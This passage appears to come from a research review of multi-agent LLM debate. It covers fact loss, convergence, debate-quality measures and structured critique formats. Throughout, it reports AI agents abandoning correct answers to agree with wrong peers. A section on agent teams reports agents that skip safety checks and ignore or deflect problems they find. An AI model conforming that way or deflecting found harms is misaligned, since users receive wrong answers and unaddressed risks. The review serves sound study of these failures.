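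The two versions may also yield for different reasons. In the main test, each prompt ended with "The correct answer is (" and the next letter the model produced counted as its answer. A base model may repeat the peers' letter just because it is a likely continuation, while a finished model may treat the peers' answers as evidence or favour agreement. When Kumarappan and Mujoo left out the closing words, a unanimous wrong group still swayed the finished Llama model, but less. A better test would have the same model debate freely before and after preference training, with everything else unchanged.

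## Observations of debates on questions without an answer key

When a question has a known answer, researchers can classify each change of answer as a correction or a mistake. They can't do this for many of the questions that people might give to a group of agents. Policy choices and moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer. Forecasts and investments eventually get a result, but it comes too late to guide the debate, and a sound decision can still lose money. Researchers can't calculate resistance or receptivity without knowing who was right.

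Researchers have therefore looked at which facts agents still mention at the end of a debate, whether their positions change, and whose view prevails. Few of these studies include a control condition without peers.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through debates about 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 split the background to each question into short factual statements, about 12 for a dilemma and 16 for a news story. It marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change someone's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts, was told to argue for yes or no, and wrote an opening post that mentioned all its facts. In each of three rounds, it then read other agents' posts and restated its view in one paragraph.

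The opening posts together contained almost every critical fact. The table shows how many of these facts still appeared in at least one agent's post after three rounds in which all the agents read one another's posts.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 78% | 72% |

When GPT-4.1 agents could read only some of their peers, the loss on news stories reached about 72%.

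Wan and colleagues also ran a no-peer control with GPT-4.1, in which agents rewrote their own posts three times. On news stories, the group lost 19 percentage points of its critical facts in the control and 68 in the full debate, so most of the loss came from the exchange between agents. GPT-4.1 may be an extreme case. It lost the most facts of the three models, and it also tends to be brief. Its descriptions of news articles averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

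The prompts also made facts easy to lose. In later rounds, they contained the agent's last post and its peers' posts, but not the agent's original facts. An agent that left a detail out of one post could recover it only from another agent's post. A system that repeated the original facts every round might lose far fewer of them. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared record of the evidence.

In one dilemma, a person had repeatedly reminded their boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday together, and now planned to say nothing more and travel alone if necessary. A GPT-4.1 agent initially judged that this person was in the wrong and mentioned six facts. After two rounds it mentioned only two of the six, plus one new one, and it eventually changed sides. Wan and colleagues suspect that losing the facts made it easier to persuade. But the agent also cited its peers' arguments about healthy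 boundaries, which are relevant reasons in a moral dispute, so this isn't a clear case of capitulation.

This agent scored 2/7, or 29%, for keeping its facts, because the measure divides the number of facts in both its original set and its post by the number in either. An agent that kept all six of its facts and added six from its peers would score only 50%. The losses of 61% to 85% that Wan and colleagues report for individual agents therefore overstate how much the agents dropped. The group figures in the table don't have this problem, because every fact belonged to the group from the start.

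GPT-5 judged that the facts left in the group's posts after three rounds gave a significantly misleading picture of 58% of the news stories and 65% of the dilemmas. Wan and colleagues separately tested the group on dilemmas on which people largely agreed and which a single model had judged correctly from the full background. The group's majority got 19% of them wrong. Because the test included only dilemmas the single model got right, the group could only match it or do worse, so the result doesn't show that debate is worse overall.

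Telling agents to be stubborn kept their opinions more varied but hardly affected how many facts survived. Persistent disagreement alone therefore does not show that agents genuinely disagree, because an agent can keep its position after losing the grounds for it.

A mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents kept 60% of the critical news facts, while a group of three GPT versions kept 36%. Most of this advantage probably came from including Gemini and Qwen, which drop fewer facts, because the three models in the mixed group averaged 56% when each debated only with copies of itself.

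### Labels that become more alike

*Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) reports convergence in 7,500 simulated discussions. Groups of two, three or five open models summarized the theme of an online comment in a short label, as social scientists do when they analyse interviews. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 70B and versions of Gemma and Mistral. Each model wrote a label, refined it over one to five rounds while reading one-sentence summaries of the discussion, and then wrote a final label.

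Parfenova and colleagues found that the labels grew more alike with discussion, but the choice of prompt made more difference than four extra rounds. They measured shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. With five models and a prompt that defined the task formally, the average rose from 0.62 after one round to 0.71 after five. With a prompt that asked for a social scientist's perspective, it rose from 0.28 to 0.33.

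The estimated number of independent directions in which the labels varied fell from 7.7 to 0.4 in groups of five but only from 13.6 to 13.1 in pairs. A value below one is hard to interpret literally and probably reflects many nearly identical labels.

Agreement sometimes made the labels worse. Five models began one discussion with labels such as "Compassionate Condemnation" and "Misguided Compassion", and all ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". A minority report might have preserved the distinctions missing from this final label. In another discussion, the models settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which kept the main point of their first labels and stated it more clearly.

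Parfenova and colleagues did not include a no-peer control. In the last step, every model also wrote its final label from the same discussion history, which made agreement more likely, and the largest increase in shared wording came at the end. Some models' labels resembled what others wrote next, which Parfenova and colleagues interpret as uneven influence. But all the models were describing the same comment, so similar labels don't prove that one model influenced another.

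### Opinions that barely move

Positions shifted much less in other debates. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three agents discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. The agents ran on three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. These models are newer than most in debate research, though not the strongest of late 2026.

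Each agent first chose an answer alone. At every turn, it replied to a peer, rated its agreement with the peer's message and restated its own answer. The peer saw only the reply. Qian varied the debate's tone by telling agents to seek common ground, telling them to stress-test each position, or giving no instruction about tone.

Tone had a large effect on how often agents reported strong agreement. Depending on the group, they did so in 71% to 96% of replies under the friendly instruction and 10% to 19% under the hostile one. But Qian found that agents chose the same option in their first and last answers in 92% to 97% of cases.

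An exchange about whether university matters more for boys than for girls shows how both can happen. Terra and Inkling completely disagreed with the statement. Under the hostile instruction, Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the criticism and rewrote its explanation but kept its answer.

Agents that switched options had often conceded the point openly. When an agent strongly agreed with a peer that had just opposed it, it switched every time in GPT-5.6-only groups and 55% of the time in mixed groups, though each figure comes from only 16 to 20 turns. Agents that answered opposition with further disagreement switched at most 3% of the time.

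Qian then secretly told one agent to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent disagreed in 76% of its replies, up from 26% in the original debates, but changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%.

Arguments could still weaken an agent's support for what it had written. Qian asked Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling to rate their own earlier statements from 1 to 7, either after a peer's argument or after neutral filler of similar length. In exchanges where both sides kept disagreeing, Qwen's average rating was 5.8 after the argument and 6.7 after the filler. Inkling's ratings were almost the same in both cases. The filler controlled for the effect of extra text, so the argument itself lowered Qwen's rating.

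Stable answers don't show that the agents would resist pressure, because many faced little of it. Even without an instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered. A better test would include only agents whose peers had chosen a different option. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools, since agents with the same context have little new to tell one another.

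Positions converged in Wan and colleagues' debates but barely moved in Qian's, and the origin of those positions may help explain the difference. Wan and colleagues gave their agents different facts and assigned them opposing positions, while Qian's agents defended opinions they had formed themselves. An agent may abandon an assigned position simply because the model never favoured it. In Wan and colleagues' debates, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave directly in 59% to 76% of cases. Their no-peer control measured facts, not positions, so it can't show how much of the change in positions came from peers.

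### Scoring how a debate unfolds

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, tried to judge debates by how agents reach agreement. Agents running GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B or Gemini 1.5 Pro played city-planning stakeholders or political figures. Over up to five rounds, they rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Another model scored the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1. Pitre and colleagues combined these numbers into four measures:

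- Engagement is the average change in an agent's rating between rounds, with each change multiplied by the reasoning score of the message that explains it.
- Responsiveness measures how often agents move towards the average position of the others, again taking the reasoning score into account.
- Influence asymmetry measures whether agents mostly move towards one particular peer.
- Balance measures whether disagreement shrinks gradually or collapses in one round.

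For influence asymmetry, let *p*(*a*) be the share of all such movement that goes towards agent *a*, and let *A* be the number of agents. The score is

1 − *H* / log *A*, where *H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*).

The score is 0 if all agents are equally influential and 1 if all movement goes towards one of them. For example, if one agent attracts four moves and two others attract one each, with all moves weighted equally, the score is 0.21.

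Balance is calculated by dividing the largest one-round fall in disagreement by the total fall and subtracting the result from 1. The score is reduced further if disagreement repeatedly rises and falls. A group that reaches agreement in one step scores about 0, and one that takes three equal steps scores about 0.67. A group persuaded at once by a decisive point would therefore score as low as one that capitulates at once.

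As a test of the measures, human judges compared 60 pairs of debates in each domain and chose the debate in each pair with better deliberation. The average of the four measures matched their choice 70% to 75% of the time. Whether the agents had reached consensus was a much worse predictor, matching their choice 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the judges were told to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are largely what the measures are designed to capture.

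Pitre and colleagues also tried the measures on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, which do have an answer key. When most agents began with a wrong answer, groups with high scores recovered 74% of the time and groups with low scores 40%. Part of this gap may come from how the measures are defined, since a group can't usually recover unless agents change their answers, and engagement and responsiveness scores both rise when they do.

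None of the measures reliably separates persuasion from capitulation. An agent's responsiveness score rises when it moves towards the group, whether it was persuaded or gave in. Only the reasoning score can distinguish the two, and an agent that gives in may still write a good justification. The measures do detect blatant capitulation. When Pitre and colleagues told GPT-4o agents to agree without evidence, engagement fell by 64% and responsiveness by 31%.

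### Portfolios that converged despite instructions

Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, tried to prevent this kind of convergence. (They are a different team from the one that studied false claims in group chats.) Their agents, most of which ran on GPT-5-mini, chose portfolios for past market periods between 2021 and 2025. Each agent specialized in an area such as the wider economy, company value, risk or price patterns. The agents proposed portfolios, criticized one another's proposals and revised their own.

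The prompts strongly encouraged independence. For example, the economy specialist had instructions not to abandon its view "simply because another agent presents a compelling company story". The agents also used a structured critique format, which required them to number their claims, cite evidence and state what would prove each claim wrong. Each critique had to address a numbered claim, and the recipient had to accept or rebut it with a justification.

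In a five-round debate, four agents initially wanted to hold between 10% and 50% of their portfolios in cash. By round five, all of them wanted between 55% and 61%. Their portfolios converged most at the first revision, before an automatic controller that adjusted the tone of the critiques could respond.

Huang and colleagues call this sycophantic convergence, but imitation can't explain all of it. No agent had proposed more than 50% cash at the start, so copying or averaging the first proposals would have kept everyone at or below that level. The whole group also became more cautious, possibly because several rounds of criticism favoured arguments for low-risk choices, which Huang and colleagues note are easy to defend. The study had no control in which an agent revised alone, so agents might have moved towards cash even without peers. The team tested this long debate on only two market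 scenarios.

A larger test somewhat supports the idea that debate increases caution. Across 35 scenarios, the average portfolio of three agents that did not debate held 7.5% cash. After a round of critique, revision and a final judgment, the figure was 12.6%.

Models that share a default can appear to have influenced one another. In one scenario, three set-ups with different combinations of models produced exactly the same portfolio, with every stock weighted equally. Huang and colleagues cite this as evidence of sycophantic convergence, but the set-ups ran separately and could not influence one another, and equal weighting is an obvious choice for an uncertain investor.

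When revision made two agents' portfolios too similar, the system had the agents revise again with a 10% cap on changes to each portfolio. The average Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) rose from 0.50 to 0.64 over 35 scenarios, while gentler reminders had no measurable effect. The gain nearly disappeared when the researchers added a third agent, and it could be due to chance, given how many experiments they ran. The cap also restricts good revisions as much as bad ones.

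The trading results also cast doubt on reasoning scores like those Pitre and colleagues used. Structured prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84, but across 210 runs the correlation between reasoning scores and the Sharpe ratio was 0.07. A debate can therefore get a high reasoning score from a model without leading to better decisions. Share prices are noisy, though, so the weak correlation doesn't show that good reasoning is useless.

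### How much agreement forms without peers

Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared several debate protocols against a no-peer control. Three agents, running Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and gpt-oss-20B, estimated how world events would affect US inflation. They discussed each of 20 events over two rounds, with five runs per event.

| What agents could read | Messages that named a peer and took a stance | Consensus score |
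|---|---|---|
| Messages from earlier in the same round | 32% | 0.43 |
| All messages from the previous round | 28% | 0.36 |
| The previous round, with the lowest-rated agent silenced | 26% | 0.65 |
| No peers | – | 0.33 |

Zargari Marandi describes a trade-off between interaction and convergence. Agents referred to one another most when they could read messages from the same round, and their forecasts converged most when a judge model silenced the lowest-rated agent. The differences between these two designs were statistically significant. But if silencing an agent removes the forecast furthest from the rest, the consensus score may rise even if no agent changes its forecast. Silencing also gives agents fewer chances to refer to one another, so the design may produce much of the trade-off.

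The comparison with agents that read no peers is more relevant to capitulation. Agents that read the whole previous round, as in standard debate, scored 0.36, while agents that read no peers scored 0.33. The difference was not statistically significant.

Random variation alone can produce a consensus score close to the 0.33 that Zargari Marandi found without peers, so that score doesn't prove that agents converge on their own. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecasts' final variance to their initial variance, with negative results counted as zero. Suppose the variance falls from 1 to 0.4 in half of the runs and rises from 1 to 1.6 in the other half. The average variance hasn't changed, but the scores are 0.6 and 0, which average 0.3.

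Peers had little measurable effect on agreement in this standard design, whereas Wan and colleagues' control showed that peers caused most of the loss of facts. Each outcome therefore needs its own control to separate the effect of peers from the effects of models reconsidering their answers on their own, a shared default or an instruction to produce a common answer.

### When agents leave the checking to others

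A group of agents can also fail without any of them giving up an answer. Srinivasan et al. (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of agents acted less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked for problems less often and more often ignored or deflected the problems they found. The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member does less because someone else could act.

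Srinivasan and colleagues found that a single agent scored 24 percentage points higher on safety than a team. When they adjusted for whether each run had tested for harm, discovered it and fixed it, the gap shrank to 4 points, so differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the original gap.

Naming one agent as safety lead raised the team's score by 26 points, enough to close the gap. Adding a written safety document brought the gain to 32 points. The document alone brought a modest gain, apparently by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the work rather than by making them check more. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help, although the analysis lists group chat among the measures that restored a single agent's pattern of testing and fixing.

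Diffusion of responsibility needs a different remedy from capitulation. An agent that leaves testing to others may never form a view of its own to give up, so asking it in private would reveal no hidden objection. Requiring agents to justify every change of answer wouldn't help either, because no answer changes. Appointing a lead makes it more likely that someone looks for faults, but the lead could still find one and then withdraw the objection when the rest of the team disagrees, as one of Shu's code judges did.

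## Trials of formats that require a reason for each claim and each change of answer

If a structured critique format requires an agent to name the step it disputes or explain why it changed its answer, deferring takes more work, and readers can see the agent's stated reason.

In the example of 17 × 24, A first answered 408, while B and C both miscalculated 17 × 4 as 58 and answered 398. Under such a format, A's next message might look like either column of this table.

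| Part of the message | A keeps 408 | A moves to 398 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 17 × 4 = 68 | 17 × 4 = 58 |
| Ground | 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 28 | 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 18 |
| Stance on B's claim that 17 × 4 = 58 | Disagree: 7 × 4 is 28, so the total is 68 | Agree: 40 + 18 = 58 |
| Answer | 408 | 398 |

If A keeps 408, B and C can see from its objection exactly which line to recheck. If A moves to 398, it has to justify the change with an obvious error such as 7 × 4 = 18. The format doesn't prevent A from writing that line, and the line may have played no part in the switch, since models often settle on a new answer before writing any reasoning. A format might therefore prevent bad changes of answer or only make them easier to spot, and evidence for one effect isn't evidence for the other.

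### The Grounded Debate Protocol

Agents that agree on an answer can still contradict one another about why it is right. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but explain its effect by three incompatible mechanisms. At most one explanation can be right, but all three agents still count as votes for atropine.

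To bring such differences into the open, Wang and Yang wrote a set of prompts called the Grounded Debate Protocol. Each message has up to three labelled parts:

- CLAIM is a single medical statement that evidence could refute.
- GROUND names a fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim.
- STANCE, which agents add once they have read their peers, says whether the agent agrees with, disagrees with or extends a specific claim by another agent, and why. An agent that disagrees has to supply a ground of its own.

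The prompt also tells agents not to change their answers just because others disagree. They may switch only if they find a factual error in their own reasoning or a peer offers a more compelling ground. The protocol needs no extra model calls and makes responses about 9% longer.

Wang and Yang tested the protocol on 500 questions from MedQA and 499 from MedThink-Bench. MedQA resembles the US medical licensing exam and gives four options per question, while MedThink-Bench covers ten medical fields and gives up to ten options. Three copies of Qwen2.5-72B answered each question, debated it for one round and voted. Wang and Yang compared the protocol with Du and colleagues' standard debate and with a vote among agents that never debated. They repeated the test with Llama 3.3-70B on 100 of the MedThink-Bench questions.

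The main outcome was whether agents that chose the majority answer also reasoned alike. A program splits two agents' responses into steps and compares every step in one with every step in the other. If a language classifier puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.7, the pair of steps scores −1. Otherwise, the score is their similarity in meaning, as measured by a text-embedding model. The program keeps only the highest score for each step, averages these scores in both directions, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

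Suppose X and Y each write two steps. X's first step has a similarity of 0.9 to Y's first and 0.4 to Y's second. X's second step has a similarity of 0.3 to Y's first and contradicts Y's second. X's best matches are 0.9 and 0.3, and Y's are 0.9 and 0.4. These four values average 0.625, which rescales to 0.81. The contradiction doesn't affect the score, because both steps involved have a better match elsewhere. A step counts as contradicted only if it contradicts everything in the other agent's response, so the contradiction rates below probably miss many conflicts.

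| Qwen2.5-72B | MedQA: alignment | MedQA: steps contradicted | MedThink-Bench: alignment | MedThink-Bench: steps contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 0.895 | 10.8% | 0.895 | 16.1% |
| Standard debate, round 0 | 0.895 | 10.4% | 0.896 | 14.4% |
| Standard debate, after one round | 0.892 | 3.5% | 0.881 | 5.4% |
| Grounded debate, round 0 | 0.912 | 11.7% | 0.912 | 13.7% |
| Grounded debate, after one round | 0.952 | 9.8% | 0.953 | 12.7% |

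After standard debate, agents contradicted one another less, but their reasoning was no more alike, and on MedThink-Bench it was less alike. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. With the protocol, the agents' reasoning became much more alike. The gain over standard debate was 1.43 standard deviations on MedQA, 1.62 on MedThink-Bench, and 1.99 with Llama. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

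In round 0, before agents had read anything from their peers, writing claims and grounds raised alignment on MedQA by 0.62 standard deviations. The debate round, in which agents took stances, added another 1.51.

Grounded debate did not make the answers more accurate. On MedQA, the vote without debate was right 83.8% of the time, standard debate 84.2% and grounded debate 81.4%. On MedThink-Bench the figures were 41.5%, 41.5% and 39.1% with Qwen, and 49%, 47% and 43% with Llama. Grounded debate therefore scored 2.4 to 6.0 points below the vote in all three comparisons. None of these differences is statistically significant, though the gap between grounded and standard debate on MedQA came close to significance (*p* = 0.061). Wang and Yang do not claim that grounded debate improves accuracy.

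### Does the protocol stop agents from giving way?

Wang and Yang report that the protocol eliminates "sycophantic convergence". They took the 50 correctly answered questions with the lowest alignment in each system and sorted them by type of failure. Standard debate produced sycophantic convergence in 11 of the 50 on MedQA and 15 on MedThink-Bench, while the protocol produced none.

This result follows almost entirely from the definition. Wang and Yang count a case as sycophantic convergence when an agent gives the majority answer with no reasoning steps, but the protocol requires every agent to write a claim and a ground. An agent that copied both B's answer and B's ground would not count. Such copying does seem to happen. Wang and Yang cite *ConsensAgent* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) for the observation that agents may reach consensus by copying explanations.

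The standard debate prompt may also have produced some of these cases, because its last instruction asks agents to use the other responses as additional information and provide an answer in a set form, without asking again for reasoning. The sorting rule also doesn't seem to check whether an agent changed its answer, so these cases could include agents that chose the majority answer from the start and restated it without reasoning steps.

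Bare replies might also explain why Wang and Yang could not calculate alignment for 76 of the 500 MedQA questions (15.2%) after standard debate, compared with 0.4% before it. They attribute this to debates that ended without a majority. But standard debate was right on 421 questions, so if all 76 missing questions had been three-way splits that counted as errors, the vote would have been right on 421 of the other 424, which is hard to believe. Some of the missing questions may instead have had a majority whose members wrote nothing to compare. The missing questions also weaken the evidence for the consistency illusion, because the fall in contradictions becomes a rise under the most pessimistic assumption about them.

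Making agents' reasoning more similar is also a doubtful goal. Another failure the protocol eliminated, which Wang and Yang class as severe, was "complementary reasoning", in which agents reach the same answer by different routes that don't conflict. But suppose one agent finds 17 × 24 by adding 340 and 68, and another by subtracting 17 from 17 × 25 = 425. Both get 408, and their agreement is better evidence than two copies of the same sum, because a single slip is unlikely to have affected both. A format that brings all agents to the same grounds could therefore leave the group with fewer effective independent voters.

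Requiring stances also raises the similarity between agents' messages because agents have to discuss one another's claims. Wang and Yang acknowledge that this gives the messages a shared vocabulary and structure, and they tried to rule out a purely verbal effect. Deleting the labels CLAIM, GROUND and STANCE reduced the gain in similarity by only 6% to 10%, but the restated claims remained in the text. When GPT-4o judged the overall logic, it also rated the agents' reasoning as more alike after grounded debate than after standard debate (4.86 against 4.50 out of 5).

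The most useful check compares the agents' explanations with a list of points that medical experts thought a good explanation should contain. Agents that never debated covered 88.8% of these points, while agents in a standard debate ended with 80.2%, a loss similar to the loss of facts that Wan and colleagues observed. With the protocol, coverage began at 88.2% and ended at 85.6%. The protocol thus seems to prevent nearly two thirds of the loss, but it did not make explanations more complete than they were without debate.

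Some evidence also suggests that the protocol makes errors visible. In one case about a patient in shock from blood loss, two agents wrote that the resistance of the blood vessels falls, when it actually rises, and then corrected themselves in the same response. Among the 50 low-alignment cases, the number with contradictory premises rose from 2 to 12 on MedQA and from 1 to 15 on MedThink-Bench. Wang and Yang think the format exposes conflicts that vaguer text would hide. The increase is partly an artefact of always sorting 50 cases, because a fall in some types of failure means a rise in others. But the overall contradiction rate was also higher than after standard debate, which fits their explanation.

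Wang and Yang report the accuracy of the vote but not how often agents gave up right answers or corrected wrong ones, so their results don't show whether the rule for switching answers protects correct agents. Hussain and Nielbo tested a similar rule, an instruction to have a specific reason, and it made models both harder to mislead and harder to correct. Wang and Yang's trial can't show whether writing the reason down avoids that trade-off.

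### Requiring a flaw and a new step

A format can also specify what an agent must do before it changes its answer. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, first ran debates with Du and colleagues' prompt and found little gain. Agents often dropped correct answers for a peer's confident but wrong one, and when answers conflicted they tended to choose the longer explanation. Such sycophantic changes occurred in 28% of debates between three copies of Qwen-1.5B.

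The replacement format, reflect–critique–refine, has three rules. An agent must say why its current answer might be wrong. It must then criticize the explanations of exactly two peers, naming a flaw or a step it cannot verify. It may change its answer only if it adds at least one new step of reasoning.

In the multiplication example, A would have to address the line 17 × 4 = 58 in both peers' work. B could move to 408 only by adding a step, such as 7 × 4 = 28, and so could not just copy A's answer. But B would also have to criticize A's correct solution. B could do this honestly by naming a step it can't verify, although a model that has to find fault may well invent an error. The last rule also favours keeping an answer, because an agent needs a new step only to change it.

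The table compares a single model with a three-agent debate under these rules, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), a harder variant (GSM-Plus) and difficult school science questions (ARC-Challenge).

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.8% → 72.3% | 42.0% → 53.3% | 69.2% → 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.1% → 85.1% | 61.8% → 68.0% | 83.5% → 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7% → 91.2% | 68.6% → 74.2% | 87.2% → 91.6% |
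| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.8% → 93.3% | 71.8% → 77.3% | 90.3% → 93.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6% → 73.8% | 45.7% → 51.1% | 73.1% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.7% → 82.2% | 55.6% → 60.8% | 77.7% → 85.1% |

The average gain is 6.5 points on GSM-Plus and 2 to 3 points on the other two tests. We can't tell from these figures how much the rules contributed, because a vote among three answers often beats a single answer even when the models don't discuss them. Srivastava and colleagues list a single model and the original debate prompt as baselines, but not a vote.

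They also report that the new rules reduced sycophancy, which they measure as the share of agents that switch to a peer's wrong answer without adding new reasoning. The format forbids the behaviour being counted, as it did with Wang and Yang's measure. An agent that switches to 398 and adds the step 7 × 4 = 18 has followed the rules but made the group less accurate. The number of right-to-wrong changes is a better test because adding reasoning to a wrong switch doesn't change the count.

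Srivastava and colleagues mainly wanted the debates as training material. They trained a single model on the reasoning, mostly rewarding it for matching the answer the agents had agreed on. For all six models, the trained version beat the three-agent debate on GSM-Plus. Because the training uses no answer key, the model also learns any mistake the agents agreed on. After training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6 points higher on GSM-Plus but 2 points lower on GSM8K, and the researchers found that its training examples relied too much on shortcuts.

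### When every debate looks well argued

In some formats, each agent supplies only one part of the argument. *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues, 2026) takes the parts from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, in which a claim rests on grounds, a warrant explains why the grounds support the claim, and a rebuttal states when the claim would fail. For the claim 17 × 24 = 408, the grounds are 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and the warrant is the rule that you can multiply by 20 and by 4 separately and add the results.

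Five Qwen2.5-72B agents scored 72 school essays from 1 to 6. Four agents took turns reading everything written so far and adding one part of Toulmin's model of argument, and the fifth gave the final score. The system matched the human score on 20 essays (28%), compared with the 17% expected from random guessing on a sample with 12 essays at each score.

Two researchers then labelled every message by its function, such as justification, agreement or objection. In debates that ended with the right score, agents tended to justify their views using the official scoring criteria and to agree. In the other debates, they proposed scores, challenged them and replied without consistently referring to the criteria.

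Khatri and colleagues rewrote the prompts accordingly. The warrant agent had to name the relevant criterion before judging whether the essay met it, and only the claim and rebuttal agents could propose scores. On the same 72 essays, the revised system matched the human score on 29, or 40%. It newly matched 17 essays but no longer matched 8. This change is significant in the one-sided test the researchers used (*p* = 0.036), but the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.07. They had also designed the changes after studying debates about these same essays, so new essays would provide a fairer test.

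The new prompts changed the debates far more than they changed the scores. Messages with a justification rose from 52 to 225 out of 360, while those with an objection fell from 57 to 12. Debates that ended in right answers had previously differed clearly from those that ended in wrong ones, but the researchers could no longer tell them apart in their analysis. They count this as a sign that the redesign worked as intended, but acknowledge that the prompts may only have made every debate sound well grounded.

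If so, requiring reasons makes wrong scores harder to spot. When agents were free to leave out the criteria, an omission was a warning that the score might be wrong. Once every agent had to cite them, 43 of the 72 debates contained the right kind of justification and still ended on the wrong score. To find those debates, a reader has to check whether each justification is true.

The trial also can't show which change helped, because Khatri and colleagues altered several prompts at once. They did not compare the debate with one agent working alone under the same criteria, so naming the criterion may improve scoring even without debate.

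### Accepting or rejecting each critique

*PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes agents respond to criticism one item at a time. Five agents answer a question, then debate for five rounds. In each round, every agent receives critiques from two peers, who each give a verdict and a justification. It then revises its answer and marks each critique as accepted or rejected.

This creates a record of who persuaded whom, which the system uses to decide who criticizes whom next. An agent's influence score is a running average of how often its peers accept its critiques. If old and new results have equal weight, an agent that starts at 0 and has both its critiques accepted rises to 0.5. The system tends to give influential agents fewer peers to criticize, so that no single agent dominates. It also tends to assign confident agents to criticize unsure ones with a different answer, and to avoid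 using agents with low confidence as critics.

The influence rule applies whether the agent persuaded its peers of something true or false. It limits the damage from a persuasive agent that is wrong, but it also restricts an agent that keeps finding real mistakes.

Feng and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-30B, on four sets of questions. PEAR scored highest in all 24 combinations of model and question set, averaging 75%. Debate averaged 69%, both when every agent criticized every other and when critics were random, and a vote without debate averaged 59%.

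The scores without debate are suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-14B alone scored 82.5% on GSM8K here but 92.8% in Srivastava and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-30B scored 34.5% alone and 66.5% with PEAR on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In another study, described below, the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 70.8% on MATH-500 without debate. The studies used different prompts and samples of questions, but something in this set-up seems to have held single agents back, and repeated rounds may have helped agents recover. Comparing PEAR with other debates is more informative, since those agents also had several rounds.

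Feng and colleagues tested the system with parts removed on three smaller models. Average accuracy was 65.7% with all three rules for choosing critics and 60.4% with the best pair of rules. They did not test a version without the accept-or-reject decision, so its effect is unknown. An agent makes that decision in the same response as its revised answer, so it could settle on an answer first and then accept whichever critique supports that answer.

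### Choosing which peers an agent reads

The strongest accuracy results in this group come from a system that mainly controls what agents read. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026; not the team that used knights-and-knaves puzzles) trained two small controllers on debates with known answers, leaving the language models unchanged. One controller selects which peers each agent reads in the next round, and the other sets how random the agent's writing will be. Both use the similarity of the agents' conclusions and reasoning.

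In a published debate, three agents with different instructions had to infer the number of loops in a physics diagram from a formula containing 1/(4π)⁶. Each loop contributes a factor of 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. One agent said three, but the other two mistook the exponent for the number of loops and said six.

The controller then kept the correct agent from seeing either peer's messages. That agent reworked the formula and confirmed its answer. One of the others read both peers' messages, decided that neither had established the link between exponent and loops, derived it and changed its answer to three. The last agent insisted on six for another round, until both peers' messages contained the derivation. A vote on the first answers would have been wrong by two to one. The group recovered because agents derived the answer again and focused on the disputed step, which structured critique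 formats are meant to encourage.

Wu and colleagues also measured how lone dissenters behaved in groups of three. Harmful conformity is the share of lone dissenters with the right answer that switched to the wrong answer their two peers shared, and beneficial correction is the share of those with the wrong answer that switched to their peers' right answer.

| Qwen3-8B | Harmful conformity: standard debate | Harmful conformity: with controllers | Beneficial correction: standard debate | Beneficial correction: with controllers |
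|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

Both rates improved on all four tests, whereas nearly all the prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tried improved one rate but worsened the other. Some of these percentages probably rest on few cases. Accuracy on GSM8K was about 94%, for example, so the agents rarely faced a wrong majority. The trial also had no control without peers.

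The system was also more accurate. Across four mathematics tests, it averaged 72.3%, compared with 65.3% for standard debate, 65.2% for a vote among the three agents and 66.6% for a vote among 16 answers. It used less than half as many tokens as the 16-answer vote. On four sets of general questions, it scored 73.7%, compared with 68.2% for the three-agent vote. Training with an answer key gave the controllers an advantage, but the system also beat standard debate on kinds of question they had not trained on.

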